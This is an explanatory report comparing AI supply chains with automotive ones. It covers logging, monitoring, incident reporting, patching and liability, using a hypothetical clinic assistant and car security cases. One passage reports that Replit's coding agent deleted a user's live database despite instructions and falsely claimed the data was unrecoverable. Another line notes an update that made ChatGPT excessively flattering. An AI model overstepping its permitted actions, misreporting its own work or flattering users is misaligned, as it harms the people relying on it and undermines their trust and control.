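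When the builder runs the model itself, it can log everything, but nobody outside will notice if it doesn't. It also has to set up its own filters and monitoring, or leave them out. In the other arrangements, a provider or cloud company at least searches for some kinds of misuse.

The table applies the four arrangements to the clinic's assistant. The builder runs the assistant in every row except the last, where the clinic runs it.

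| Arrangement | Model provider | Application builder | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | Prompts, outputs and calendar requests, in many cases for 30 days | Prompts, outputs and calendar entries | Appointments, alerts, and some of what happens to patients |
| Cloud company | Usually nothing, because the cloud company holds any stored text | The same as with the API | The same as with the API |
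| No retention | Each request while the model answers it, and perhaps limited alerts later | The same, and possibly the only full record | The same as with the API |
| Open weights on the clinic's computers | Nothing | Only what the clinic sends it | All of the above, if it keeps logs |

### Looking for misuse and missing mistakes

The providers' monitoring would probably miss the clinic's problem under any of these arrangements. OpenAI keeps its abuse logs to enforce its policies and limit harmful use. Anthropic's new system looks for stolen credentials and for serious misuse, such as developing cyber or biological weapons. A patient who mentions a tight chest and accepts an appointment next Thursday has done nothing suspicious, so no classifier would flag the conversation.

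The builder has to look for such mistakes itself, and can do so better than any one clinic. Suppose the assistant misses 2% of urgent messages, and a model update raises this to 3%. A clinic that receives 50 urgent messages a month would go from missing one a month to missing 1.5 on average, which nobody would notice. A builder with 200 such clinics would see the total rise from 200 missed messages a month to 300.

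That comparison requires the clinics to report what they find. If they reported one miss in ten, the builder would see reports rise from about 20 to 30, which could be chance but would be a good reason to investigate. If no clinic reported anything, the builder could not tell from the logs alone which of the 10,000 monthly conversations about urgent symptoms had gone badly.

### Privacy, trade secrets and access to logs

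More sharing would help the companies find faults, but the clinic has good reasons not to send its patients' messages up the supply chain. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the logs may reveal how a company uses the model in its product, including things it would like to keep from competitors. The paper lists as unsolved the question of who along the AI supply chain should give access to user data. At the time, it found no model provider that had made its interaction data widely available, even in a form that protected privacy.

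Asking providers to disclose their rules is easier but achieves little by itself. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave developers a point for disclosing how outsiders could get access to usage data, but a developer could also earn the point by stating that it shared none.

One option is for the builder to share summaries instead of messages. It could tell the model provider, for example, that the rate of missed chest symptoms rose by half after an update. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also suggests research into secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Two hundred clinics could use it to calculate their combined error rate. But summaries include only what someone chose to count, and they rarely explain why a particular answer was wrong.

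Access could also depend on a trigger, such as a nurse reporting a missed message. The contract could then allow the builder to read that conversation and the provider to see a version without the patient's name. Microsoft already limits its human reviewers in a similar way. The nurse would have to report the problem quickly, though. If the patient learns six weeks later that she has heart disease, a provider that keeps logs for 30 days will have deleted the conversation.

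The third option is an agreed log format. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) covers transport systems that combine cars, roadside equipment and cloud computers. In these systems, a cloud update can change a roadside device and cause a risk in a vehicle. Three organisations then each hold part of the evidence, and none has the complete record. Butt and colleagues propose that each organisation keep the evidence for whatever happens on its own equipment, in a shared set of 20 documents. They have tested this in software on four example systems, but not yet with the companies that would have to use it.

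A useful entry for the clinic's assistant would need the time, an identifier for the request, the versions of the model and the system prompt, the calendar request, and whether the assistant alerted a nurse. None of these reveals what the patient wrote. The identifier would let each company find its own part of the record, and the versions would show whether the errors began with an update.

Some of the tools exist. Anthropic is testing a way for customers to export records to a monitoring service of their choice in OpenTelemetry, an open format for recording what software does. Customers covered by its arrangement for American health data can export only metadata, which would be enough for most of that entry.

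Logs from the finished product may still not show why it fails. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, compared three sets of AI rules and found that most of the evidence collected under them comes from around deployment. The most consequential decisions, such as the choice of training data, come earlier. A perfect log could show that the assistant often misses chest symptoms in women, but the cause might be in medical text that only the fine-tuner has seen.

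### Monitoring under EU law

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and the provider uses them to check whether the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also look at how the system interacts with other AI systems.

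This goes further than Regulation 155 in one respect, because it covers performance as well as attacks. If the assistant were high-risk, its builder would need some way to learn about missed urgent messages as well as hacking. Together, the builder's duty and the clinic's own duty to monitor the assistant come close to the shared rows in VDA's matrix.

Article 72 applies to whoever provides the finished system, not to the model provider, so it gives the builder no direct right to the model provider's logs or to news of faults found by other customers. The builder would have to get these through its written agreement with the model provider. Digital Policy Alert lists the monitoring requirement as having entered into force on 27 July 2026 with a grace period, so it does not apply yet. The European Commission's original 2025 proposal for the 2026 amendments sought to drop a standard EU-wide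 monitoring plan and give companies more flexibility. That would suit products as different as a clinic's assistant and an exam grader, but each builder could end up with its own log format.

Providers of models with systemic risk have separate duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet them. Providers that sign up must gather information after release about the model's capabilities and effects, for example by collecting user feedback, offering channels for reporting incidents, watching public forums, and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. They must also give independent evaluators access to the model.

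Several of these methods work even when the provider cannot see its customers' conversations. A provider of an open-weight model could watch forums where people discuss the model, or run a reporting channel. But the code covers large-scale dangers, and a provider could follow it carefully without asking anyone how often its model misses a heart problem.

### The signals that nobody collects

Each company could collect different signals about the clinic's assistant:

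| Signal | Best placed to collect it | Present situation |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse spread over many accounts | Model provider or cloud company | They look for it, except where customers run the model themselves |
| Change in the model after an update | Model provider | It can test for this, but the standard terms do not require it to share the results |
| Rate of missed urgent messages | Application builder, with reports from clinics | Depends on the builder's contracts |
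| Harm to a patient | Clinic | The clinic may hear about it if the patient comes back |
| The same mistake in several builders' products | Model provider, with reports from builders | No routine collection in the arrangements above |

The last row is the AI version of PerfektBlue, where one company's Bluetooth software ran in several carmakers' units. If a model underestimates how serious chest symptoms are, ten medical products built on it may each have a few unexplained mistakes. Their builders are competitors and have no reason to share what they find. The model provider could connect the reports, but at present it only invites builders to send them, and it may not know which of its customers sell medical products.

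Nobody is likely to hear about a patient who gives up on the clinic and goes to a hospital across town, because her conversation looks like a successful booking in everyone's logs. A nurse could find such cases by reading a random sample of the messages that the assistant treated as routine. If each of the 200 clinics had 2,000 routine messages a month, one of them wrongly classified, and a nurse read 100 of them, most clinics would find nothing in a year. Together the clinics would find about ten cases a month, but somebody would have to combine their results to see that.

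## Vulnerabilities and incidents: who must tell whom, and who repairs

Finding a fault does little good until a company that can repair it learns of it. In the car industry, such news usually passes from one company to the next, but in three well-known cases it arrived late or not at all. The new AI laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities but contain little about reporting them to other companies.

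### The Jeep hack

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used their laptops to take over a Jeep Cherokee while a reporter was driving it. They gained access through its Uconnect infotainment unit, which Harman had made for Fiat Chrysler, and could change the car's speed and control its brakes. A communications port on the unit was open by mistake and accepted commands from strangers.

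Fiat Chrysler had known about the port for 18 months. The dates below come mainly from a chronology that its American subsidiary, FCA US (2015), sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside firm tests the unit and finds the open port. The supplier starts work on a repair |
| July 2014 | New 2015 models get a closed port and a stricter firewall |
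| 15 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler tells NHTSA that it plans to offer owners a software update |
| 16 July 2015 | The update becomes available |
| 20 July 2015 | NHTSA receives a report from Miller and Valasek |
| 21 July 2015 | NHTSA asks for a formal safety recall |
| 22–23 July 2015 | The mobile network Sprint blocks the port |
| 23 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler recalls about 1.4 million vehicles |

The supplier had a repair for new cars within six months, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait another year. Miller and Valasek had been in contact with Fiat Chrysler for nearly nine months before they went public, according to ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015).

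Fiat Chrysler told Claims Journal (2015) that it had informed NHTSA "in a reasonable and timely manner", and that before July nobody had known exactly how an attacker could take control. The second claim may be true, since an open port alone does not let an attacker control the brakes. But the company had thought the port worth closing in new cars, and older cars had the same port.

NHTSA also wanted to know about Harman's other customers. The day after the recall, it announced in its *ODI Resume* (2015) that it would ask Harman, the radio's maker, whether other vehicles had similar units. It soon opened a separate inquiry into how similar Harman's other products were, according to the notice reprinted by Autoblog (2015). Digital Trends put the number of vehicles at about 2.8 million.

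Harman's chief executive said in August that no other vehicle had the flaw. NHTSA spent five months checking technical information and came to much the same conclusion. Hackett (2016), in *Jeep Hacking Defect Found Not to Affect Volkswagen and Audi*, quotes the agency's finding that the units in Audis and Bentleys had several layers of security and kept their communications separate. The units also connected to the rest of the car differently. So Harman could not have judged the danger from its own product alone, because the danger depended partly on what each carmaker had ordered and how its cars used the unit.

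NHTSA also looked into 30 consumer complaints but could not confirm that hackers had caused any of the problems (Krisher, 2016, *Feds*).

### The American rule for shared parts

NHTSA had good reason to ask who else bought Harman's units, because under US law a supplier has more duties when several manufacturers use the same defective part. The rules are in Part 573 of the federal transport regulations, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020).

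A vehicle manufacturer is responsible for safety defects in its vehicles, including defects in parts it bought from suppliers. Once the manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a defect is safety-related, the manufacturer has five working days to report it. If only one manufacturer uses the part, either that manufacturer or the supplier can report the defect, and the report counts for both.

If several manufacturers use the part, the supplier must report the part and each manufacturer must report its own vehicles. The supplier's report must include the name, address and telephone number of every manufacturer that bought the part to install in new vehicles or equipment. A vehicle manufacturer must name the part's maker or, if it does not know the maker, the company it bought the part from.

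With the supplier's list, NHTSA can check whether each buyer has reported. If a manufacturer misses the supplier's warning, NHTSA can call the manufacturer directly. The supplier does not take on the duty to repair, however. In an older letter, NHTSA explains that the vehicle manufacturers would have to recall the vehicles and provide the remedy.

The rule's weak point is that the five days start only when someone decides that the defect affects safety. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), Fiat Chrysler (FCA US) maintained that it had not found a legal "defect" and was recalling the vehicles to protect its customers. On that view, the deadline never started, even though the company had known about the port since January 2014.

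The list of buyers may also leave out carmakers, since a tier-2 supplier that sells only to tier-1 suppliers will list only those companies. And a flaw that lets a stranger listen to conversations in a car may not count as a safety defect.

Still, the rule applies before anyone gets hurt. When Fiat Chrysler filed its recall report, it knew of no accident or injury related to the flaw.

### BadAlloc: a supplier that did not know all its users

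In April 2021, Microsoft researchers published a group of 25 vulnerabilities they called BadAlloc. The flaws were in the functions that reserve memory for a program, which almost all software needs. They affected products from several companies, including older versions of QNX, an operating system that BlackBerry sells for cars, medical devices and factory equipment.

Other companies issued public warnings in May with the help of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, but BlackBerry did not. Politico reported that BlackBerry first denied that the flaws affected its products and later resisted a public announcement, according to ASIS International's *BlackBerry Finally Announces BadAlloc Vulnerability in QNX Devices* (2021). Politico's sources were two unnamed people who knew about the discussions, one of them a government employee.

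BlackBerry reportedly wanted to tell its direct customers privately to avoid alerting attackers, as Verdict explains. This is reasonable if the supplier can reach everyone who has the software, but BlackBerry licensed QNX to equipment manufacturers and could not identify all its users, according to SecureWorld (2021). CISA pointed out that private messages would leave those users uninformed. BlackBerry and CISA published warnings on 17 August, about four months after Microsoft's announcement.

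A public warning can reach every company in a supply chain on the same day, but the patch for BlackBerry's QNX operating system had to go through them one at a time. CISA's *BadAlloc Vulnerability Affecting BlackBerry QNX RTOS* (2021) told manufacturers to get the patch from BlackBerry and told users of safety-critical systems to contact the manufacturer of their product. The Australian government's cybersecurity centre (ACSC, 2021) added that some manufacturers would have to ask their reseller. Manufacturers that had developed their own versions of the operating system might have to write and test their own patches.

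According to ZDNet's *CISA releases alert on BadAlloc vulnerability in BlackBerry products*, some devices would have to go to another site so that technicians could physically replace their memory.

Gadgets 360 reported that BlackBerry and CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw, and that the company said it had notified potentially affected customers and made patches available. The delay may therefore have done no harm. But during those four months, a hospital that had never heard of QNX could not have known it had reason to ask its equipment supplier about the flaw.

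### PerfektBlue: a patch that did not arrive

OpenSynergy, which sells the Bluetooth software affected by PerfektBlue, did not dispute the flaws and had patches ready within about four months. At least one carmaker still had none the following summer. Paganini (2025), in *PerfektBlue Bluetooth attack allows hacking infotainment systems of Mercedes, Volkswagen, and Skoda*, gives most of the dates:

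- **17 May 2024:** PCA Cyber Security reports the flaws to OpenSynergy.
- **15 July 2024:** OpenSynergy confirms them and starts work on patches.
- **September 2024:** OpenSynergy completes the patches and supplies them to its customers.
- **November 2024:** Researchers contact Mercedes-Benz directly, according to heise online.
- **Early June 2025:** PCA confirms that cars from a fourth manufacturer have the flaws, and tells that manufacturer's security team.
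- **23 June 2025:** The fourth manufacturer says that it has received neither a notification nor a patch through its supply chain.
- **7 July 2025:** PCA publishes its findings without naming the fourth manufacturer.

OpenSynergy (2025) said only that it had supplied the patches to "our customers", which does not contradict the fourth manufacturer's account. If OpenSynergy's customer was a tier-1 supplier, OpenSynergy could have done everything its contract required while the carmaker heard nothing for nine months.

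It is unclear how many carmakers were in this position. Paganini's timeline mentions one, CyberScoop's *Researchers identify critical vulnerabilities in automotive Bluetooth systems* refers to "some" manufacturers, and CyberInsider refers to several. PCA blamed layered supply chains for the delays.

A carmaker could not easily have found the problem on its own. OpenSynergy's customers can modify its Bluetooth software to suit their products, and CyberInsider notes that it is hard to tell whether a device is vulnerable without inspecting its firmware. With a list of the software in each unit, the carmaker would at least have known to ask whether its units were affected.

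The American rule for shared parts might not have helped either, because a manufacturer might have seen no safety defect to report. Volkswagen, for example, told The Hacker News that the flaws did not affect vehicle safety, because the steering, engine and brakes have a separate control unit with its own protection. heise online called this assessment questionable, since known attacks on cars often start in the infotainment system.

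### How warnings get lost

Many warnings can get lost in a supply chain even if each company forwards most of them. If three companies in a row each forward nine out of ten, about 73 of every 100 warnings arrive. If each company also takes a month to check its own product for the flaw before forwarding the warning, the warnings that arrive are three months old.

A company may fail to forward a warning for ordinary reasons. An engineer might wrongly conclude that the company's version of the software is safe. The company might want to finish testing the patch before worrying its customers, or the only person who knew whom to call might have left. The software's maker usually cannot see any of this.

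In all three cases, somebody outside the supply chain got the news moving. Miller and Valasek planned a public talk, CISA argued with BlackBerry, and PCA contacted carmakers directly. Researchers and agencies will not do this for every flaw, particularly a dull one. (These cases are also famous because something went wrong. A patch that reaches every car on time does not make the news, so they can't tell us how often warnings get lost.)

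A contract can reduce the losses by requiring each company to forward a warning within a set number of days and to confirm that its customer has received it. If no confirmation arrives, the contract could allow the supplier to contact the next company directly. A tier-1 supplier may dislike this, since it often prefers to keep its customers to itself, but the contract could limit direct contact to security warnings.

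### Deadlines for AI companies

AI laws concentrate on reports to public authorities. The table adds whether each set of rules makes companies tell each other about incidents.

| Rules | Who reports to which authority | Deadline | Must a downstream company tell the provider? | Must the provider tell its customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The system's provider, to a national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes. Article 26 requires deployers to do so immediately | Yes, under Article 20, when it corrects or withdraws a system that breaks the rules |
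| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | The model provider, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same as Article 55 | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | No, but the provider must make such reports easier | No |
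| California, SB 53 | The frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The frontier developer, to the new state office | 72 hours | No | No |

The only duties to tell other companies are in the rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet. Those duties are between the clinic and the application builder. No rule in the table requires a model provider to warn the builder about a fault, although Article 53 requires it to keep its documentation for builders up to date. Under these rules, as under OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms, a builder that wants a warning has to negotiate for one.

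Suppose the patient with the tight chest has a serious heart attack before her Thursday appointment. If Article 73 applied, the builder would have to report to the national authority immediately after establishing that the assistant had probably contributed, and in any case within 15 days. The 15 days can start when the clinic becomes aware of the incident. If the clinic's manager took 12 days to tell the builder, the builder could have three days left to report.

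The builder would also want to ask the model provider whether a recent update had changed how the model responds to chest symptoms. Under the Code of Practice, providers have up to 14 days to answer a builder's request for information it needs to comply with the Act, so the answer could easily come too late. But Article 73 lets the builder send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

If the assistant is a medical device, Article 73 of the Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the builder would report the heart attack under the EU's rules for medical devices.

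The American laws would not cover the heart attack because they focus on catastrophic risks. In California, a "critical safety incident" includes a theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if no one is hurt or killed.

Article 73, by contrast, requires a report only after harm has occurred. If the patient had felt better and gone to work, the builder would have had nothing to report, although the assistant would have made the same mistake. The American car rule would treat these two cases alike, because it covers any defect that creates a safety risk. A similar rule for AI would lead to many more reports, and somebody would have to decide how many mistakes make a defect. Missing one message in 50 could be a defect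 in a medical assistant but acceptable in a restaurant's booking service.

An AI version of the shared-parts rule might still be useful for serious faults. A model provider that found such a fault would report it to an authority and list the companies that build on the model, and each of those companies would then report on its own product. The provider could get the names from its billing records, but it would need help from cloud companies that resell the model. The list, like a tier-2 supplier's, would leave out anyone who bought from the provider's customers.

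### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent relied on Anthropic's Claude models, so the model provider, the agent's builder and the user were three different firms.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it ran commands that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded.

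He described all this in public posts on X. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, make projects easier to restore from backups, and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

The user told the builder, and the builder repaired its product without waiting for a new model. This was sensible because a model that sometimes fails to follow an instruction is much less dangerous without access to the live database, just as the Harman units were less dangerous in cars that kept them separate from the controls.

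But only the database access was specific to Replit. Other companies' coding agents could also ignore an instruction to leave things alone, especially if they used the same model. None of the incident rules in the table would have required Replit to tell Anthropic about the fault, or Anthropic to warn other builders. They could read about it in the news because Lemkin had a large audience and the story was newsworthy. If a clinic's assistant booked the wrong appointment, other builders would probably never hear about it.

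### Repairing the cars and repairing a hosted model

Fiat Chrysler could not change the software in its customers' cars from a distance. It offered a download, let dealers install the update, and posted USB drives to owners. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) and FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) record how many vehicles had received the remedy:

| Report filed | Vehicles remedied | Share of the recall |
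|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

Sprint's repair was much faster. It blocked the port on its network, which stopped long-range attacks on the cars within about two days without owners having to do anything. The cars' software remained vulnerable until each owner installed the update. Fiat Chrysler said an attacker within about 30 metres could still reach the roughly 3% of cars whose owners subscribed to the mobile hotspot.

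A model provider that runs its own model can make a central change as quickly as Sprint did, and can correct the model itself. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering, so OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release, without users having to install anything.

The drawback is that applications may depend on the behaviour that the provider changes. Suppose the clinic's assistant alerts a nurse whenever the model's answer begins with "URGENT". The provider updates the model to recognise heart symptoms better, and the new version begins urgent answers with "This sounds urgent" instead. The model has improved, but the builder's software still checks for "URGENT", so the nurse gets no alerts.

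Providers can avoid this by offering dated versions of a model and letting builders decide when to switch. A builder can then run its test messages on the new version first. But a builder that doesn't switch keeps the old fault, much like a Jeep owner who never installs the update from the USB drive. The builder has to switch only when the provider retires the old version.

How much notice the provider should give depends on the fault. For a modest improvement in medical answers, keeping both versions available for a few weeks would let builders test properly. If strangers could use a flaw to read patients' messages, the provider should fix it at once, even if that breaks some applications, and tell builders the same day. The contract could define these two categories so that nobody has to argue about them during an emergency.

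Correcting the original model does not correct the medical model in the clinic's assistant, because the fine-tuner built that model from an earlier copy. The fine-tuner has to repeat its training on the corrected version, or find another repair, and then test the result. Manufacturers with their own versions of QNX were in much the same position when CISA warned that they might have to write their own patches.

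Meanwhile, the builder can protect patients with a simpler measure, such as sending every message that mentions the chest to a nurse. Like Sprint's block, this leaves the fault in place but makes it less dangerous. It takes an afternoon, whereas a new medical model might take months. But the builder can do this only if somebody tells it about the fault, which is a good reason for providers to send warnings before they have a repair.

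BlackBerry's reason for keeping quiet, that publicity might help attackers, applies to some faults in AI models. If a certain phrase makes a model ignore its safeguards, the provider may want to fix the flaw before announcing it. But knowing that a clinic's assistant underestimates chest pain wouldn't help an attacker, so the provider would have little reason to keep that fault secret.

### Weights that cannot be recalled

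After an open-weight release, the provider can publish a corrected model and stop offering the old one, but it cannot change or delete copies people have already downloaded or the fine-tuned models others have made from them.

A car recall works partly because the manufacturer can find the cars and write to their owners. In its July 2017 report, Fiat Chrysler listed only 2,770 of more than 1.4 million vehicles as unreachable. The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable register of users, so a private warning to known customers would miss even more people than BlackBerry's would have.

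The developer therefore has to publish a warning. It should identify the affected versions and describe the fault well enough for a builder to test for it. Developers of fine-tuned models could help by naming the original model, so that a builder using a fine-tuned medical model would know that a warning about the original may apply to its product.

Someone at the builder still has to read the warning and act on it. The provider of a hosted model can eventually switch off a version it considers dangerous. If the weights have been downloaded, the builder or the clinic has to decide to stop using them, and an outside authority may not know that it needs to ask.

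## Liability that contracts cannot remove

If a fault injures someone before a company repairs it, the injured person may sue for compensation. The liability caps and indemnities in AI providers' terms bind only the companies that accepted them. The clinic's patient never agreed to them, so they cannot reduce her compensation and can only affect which company ultimately pays it.

### How contracts move the cost

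Suppose a court awards the patient €300,000 and finds both the application builder and the model provider liable. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole sum from either company. If the builder pays, it can try to recover some of the money from the provider (called recourse).

The contract affects how the companies divide the €300,000 between themselves, and it could leave the builder bearing most of it. If the patient collects from the builder, the cap in the provider's terms might limit what the builder can recover from the provider to a small part of that sum, even if the model caused most of the harm. If the patient collects from the provider instead, an indemnity might let the provider recover the full amount from the builder.

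But an indemnity protects the provider only up to the amount the builder can pay. If the builder has €100,000 in assets and insurance, the patient can collect the other €200,000 from the provider, which must then bear that loss itself. A large provider therefore has some reason to care whether its customers test their products and carry insurance.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the old law. Member states must put the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026 and, with a few exceptions, cannot make them stricter or weaker.

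Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product, including software, even if it was not careless. One of the directive's introductory paragraphs treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). A component can also be software, or a digital service that the product needs to work. This seems to cover a model that the builder uses through an API, whether a court considers it software or a service.

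Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data they do not use for work. The builder could not use the directive to recover the value of lost customers, and the directive would not cover the loss of a business database like the one Replit's agent deleted.

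The directive exempts free and open-source software, such as a volunteer's image library, that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that releases a model's weights as part of its business may not be exempt, because supply can be commercial even if nobody pays.

### What the patient would have to prove

Suppose the builder first sells its assistant in the EU in 2027, and the patient has a serious heart attack before her Thursday appointment. She has to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it.

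A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court considers how people will foreseeably use the product, how other products will affect it, and the needs of its intended users. Patients can be expected to write to a clinic about chest pain, even if the builder sells the assistant only as a booking tool. But an assistant that misses one urgent message in 50 is not obviously defective, since the builder could argue that a busy receptionist would miss as many. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so the courts will have to decide.

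The patient also has to show that an alert to the nurse would have prevented the heart attack or made it less serious, and doctors may disagree about whether it would have.

The directive makes her task easier. Once she has shown her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. She might therefore see the provider's medical test results, which the builder cannot demand under the standard terms. If a defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

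The court also presumes a defect if the product had an obvious malfunction or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendants can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules may help the claimant less than they seem to. A defendant has to disclose only the evidence it has, and a provider may have deleted the conversation after 30 days. She also could not rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk rules until those rules apply.

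### Whom the patient can sue

Each company in the clinic's supply chain would be in a different position:

| Company | Basis for a claim | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Application builder | It made the assistant and is also liable for defective components it included | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available |
| Model provider | The model was defective and made the assistant defective | The assistant's design or the builder's instructions caused the defect |
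| Fine-tuner | The medical model was defective and made the assistant defective | The same as the provider's, or the defect is in a part that the fine-tuning did not affect |
| Clinic | Usually only ordinary national law, such as the law on medical negligence | It took reasonable care |

The clinic could become liable as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the assistant and presented itself as the maker. If the model provider is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

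The medical fine-tune was far too small to give the fine-tuner a model provider's duties under the AI Act, but the fine-tuner could still be liable to the patient. It would be difficult for the fine-tuner to argue that the defect was in a part of the model it had not affected, because fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to the new training data.

Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after the sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software still within the manufacturer's control, or from a missing safety update. A manufacturer also has control if it consents to someone else's updates. A builder that accepted terms allowing the provider to change the model could therefore be liable for a defect introduced by an update it did not notice.

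If a nurse also made a mistake, the builder would still owe the patient the full amount. The court could reduce the award if the patient was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a clear instruction to call an ambulance.

The patient may not know which companies made the assistant. If she cannot identify a liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. If the distributor does neither within a month, it becomes liable itself. Her three years to sue start only when she knows, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who could be liable. A distributor therefore has good reason to keep a record of its suppliers.

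### Recovering the money from other companies

European Union law bars contracts from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person, but national law mostly decides how much of that compensation one company can recover from another. A clause capping that recovery at twelve months' fees might therefore be enforceable in one country but not in another.

Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to recover money from that company. If the fine-tuner is small enough and has such a clause in its contract, the builder would bear the cost of the fine-tuner's mistakes. The rule does not cover a large model provider.

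The directive's right of recourse is also limited to companies that are liable under it. To recover money from the clinic, the builder would usually have to rely on its contract or on ordinary national law.

An interface agreement could help a court divide the cost between the companies. If the agreement made the provider responsible for testing the model on chest symptoms and the provider never ran the tests, the builder would have a much stronger case. The patient would not have to wait for the companies to resolve this dispute.

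### The class action over the hacked Jeep

Soon after the 2015 Jeep hack, car owners sued Fiat Chrysler and Harman, the maker of the Uconnect infotainment unit. Four plaintiffs represented everyone who had bought or leased a 2013–2015 Chrysler vehicle with the unit, according to Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022). *Federal Court Stalls Plaintiff Class Actions in Jeep Hacking Case* (Brower and Reviglio, 2020) reports that by 2020 the case had three certified classes with more than 220,000 members.

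The owners argued that they would have paid less for their vehicles if they had known about the vulnerability. Bloomberg Law's *Fiat Chrysler Beats Drivers’ Appeal in Jeep-Hacking Class Action* (2022) puts the alleged overpayment at thousands of dollars per vehicle. None of the claims was for an injury in a crash.

To sue in a US federal court, plaintiffs need "standing", which requires a real injury. An allegation of injury can be enough at first, but plaintiffs may later have to support it with evidence. When the companies challenged the owners' standing, the owners offered no evidence that they had overpaid. No vehicle except the Jeep in the demonstration had been hacked, and federal regulators had found that the free update removed the vulnerability.

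A district judge dismissed the case in March 2020, and the appeal court agreed in July 2022, with one correction. According to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2022), the judge should have dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction instead of "with prejudice", which would have prevented the owners from bringing the same claims again. After seven years, the courts had not decided whether the unit was defective or how Fiat Chrysler and Harman should share the cost.

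The EU directive would not have helped these owners either, because it does not cover a drop in a product's value. It also would not help a patient who recovered without harm after the assistant missed their urgent message. Product liability gives companies a reason to prevent injuries, but it is a poor way to deal with a vulnerability that someone finds before it hurts anybody.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

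American law has rules for deciding when the maker of a component is liable for a finished product. A 2025 order in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) sets out two ways this can happen:

- The component was defective and caused the harm.
- The component maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

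A company can therefore be liable for a component that works properly by itself, but only if the company was closely involved in integrating it into the product. Ordinary cooperation is not enough. The order contrasts Garcia with an earlier case in which Johnson Controls had worked with the carmaker Saturn to design its seats. That court found no substantial participation and noted that most components are designed to work inside a finished product.

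In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. He had been using Character.AI, the company's app for talking to AI characters. The founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google before they left to start the company.

In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to continue. At that stage, a court has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing. The judge found that these allegations supported a claim of substantial participation. The judge also wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA.

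The alleged defect was the model's humanlike behaviour in the app. The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Google told Law360 that it had not made the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

No trial tested these claims. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed in principle to settle suits by several families.

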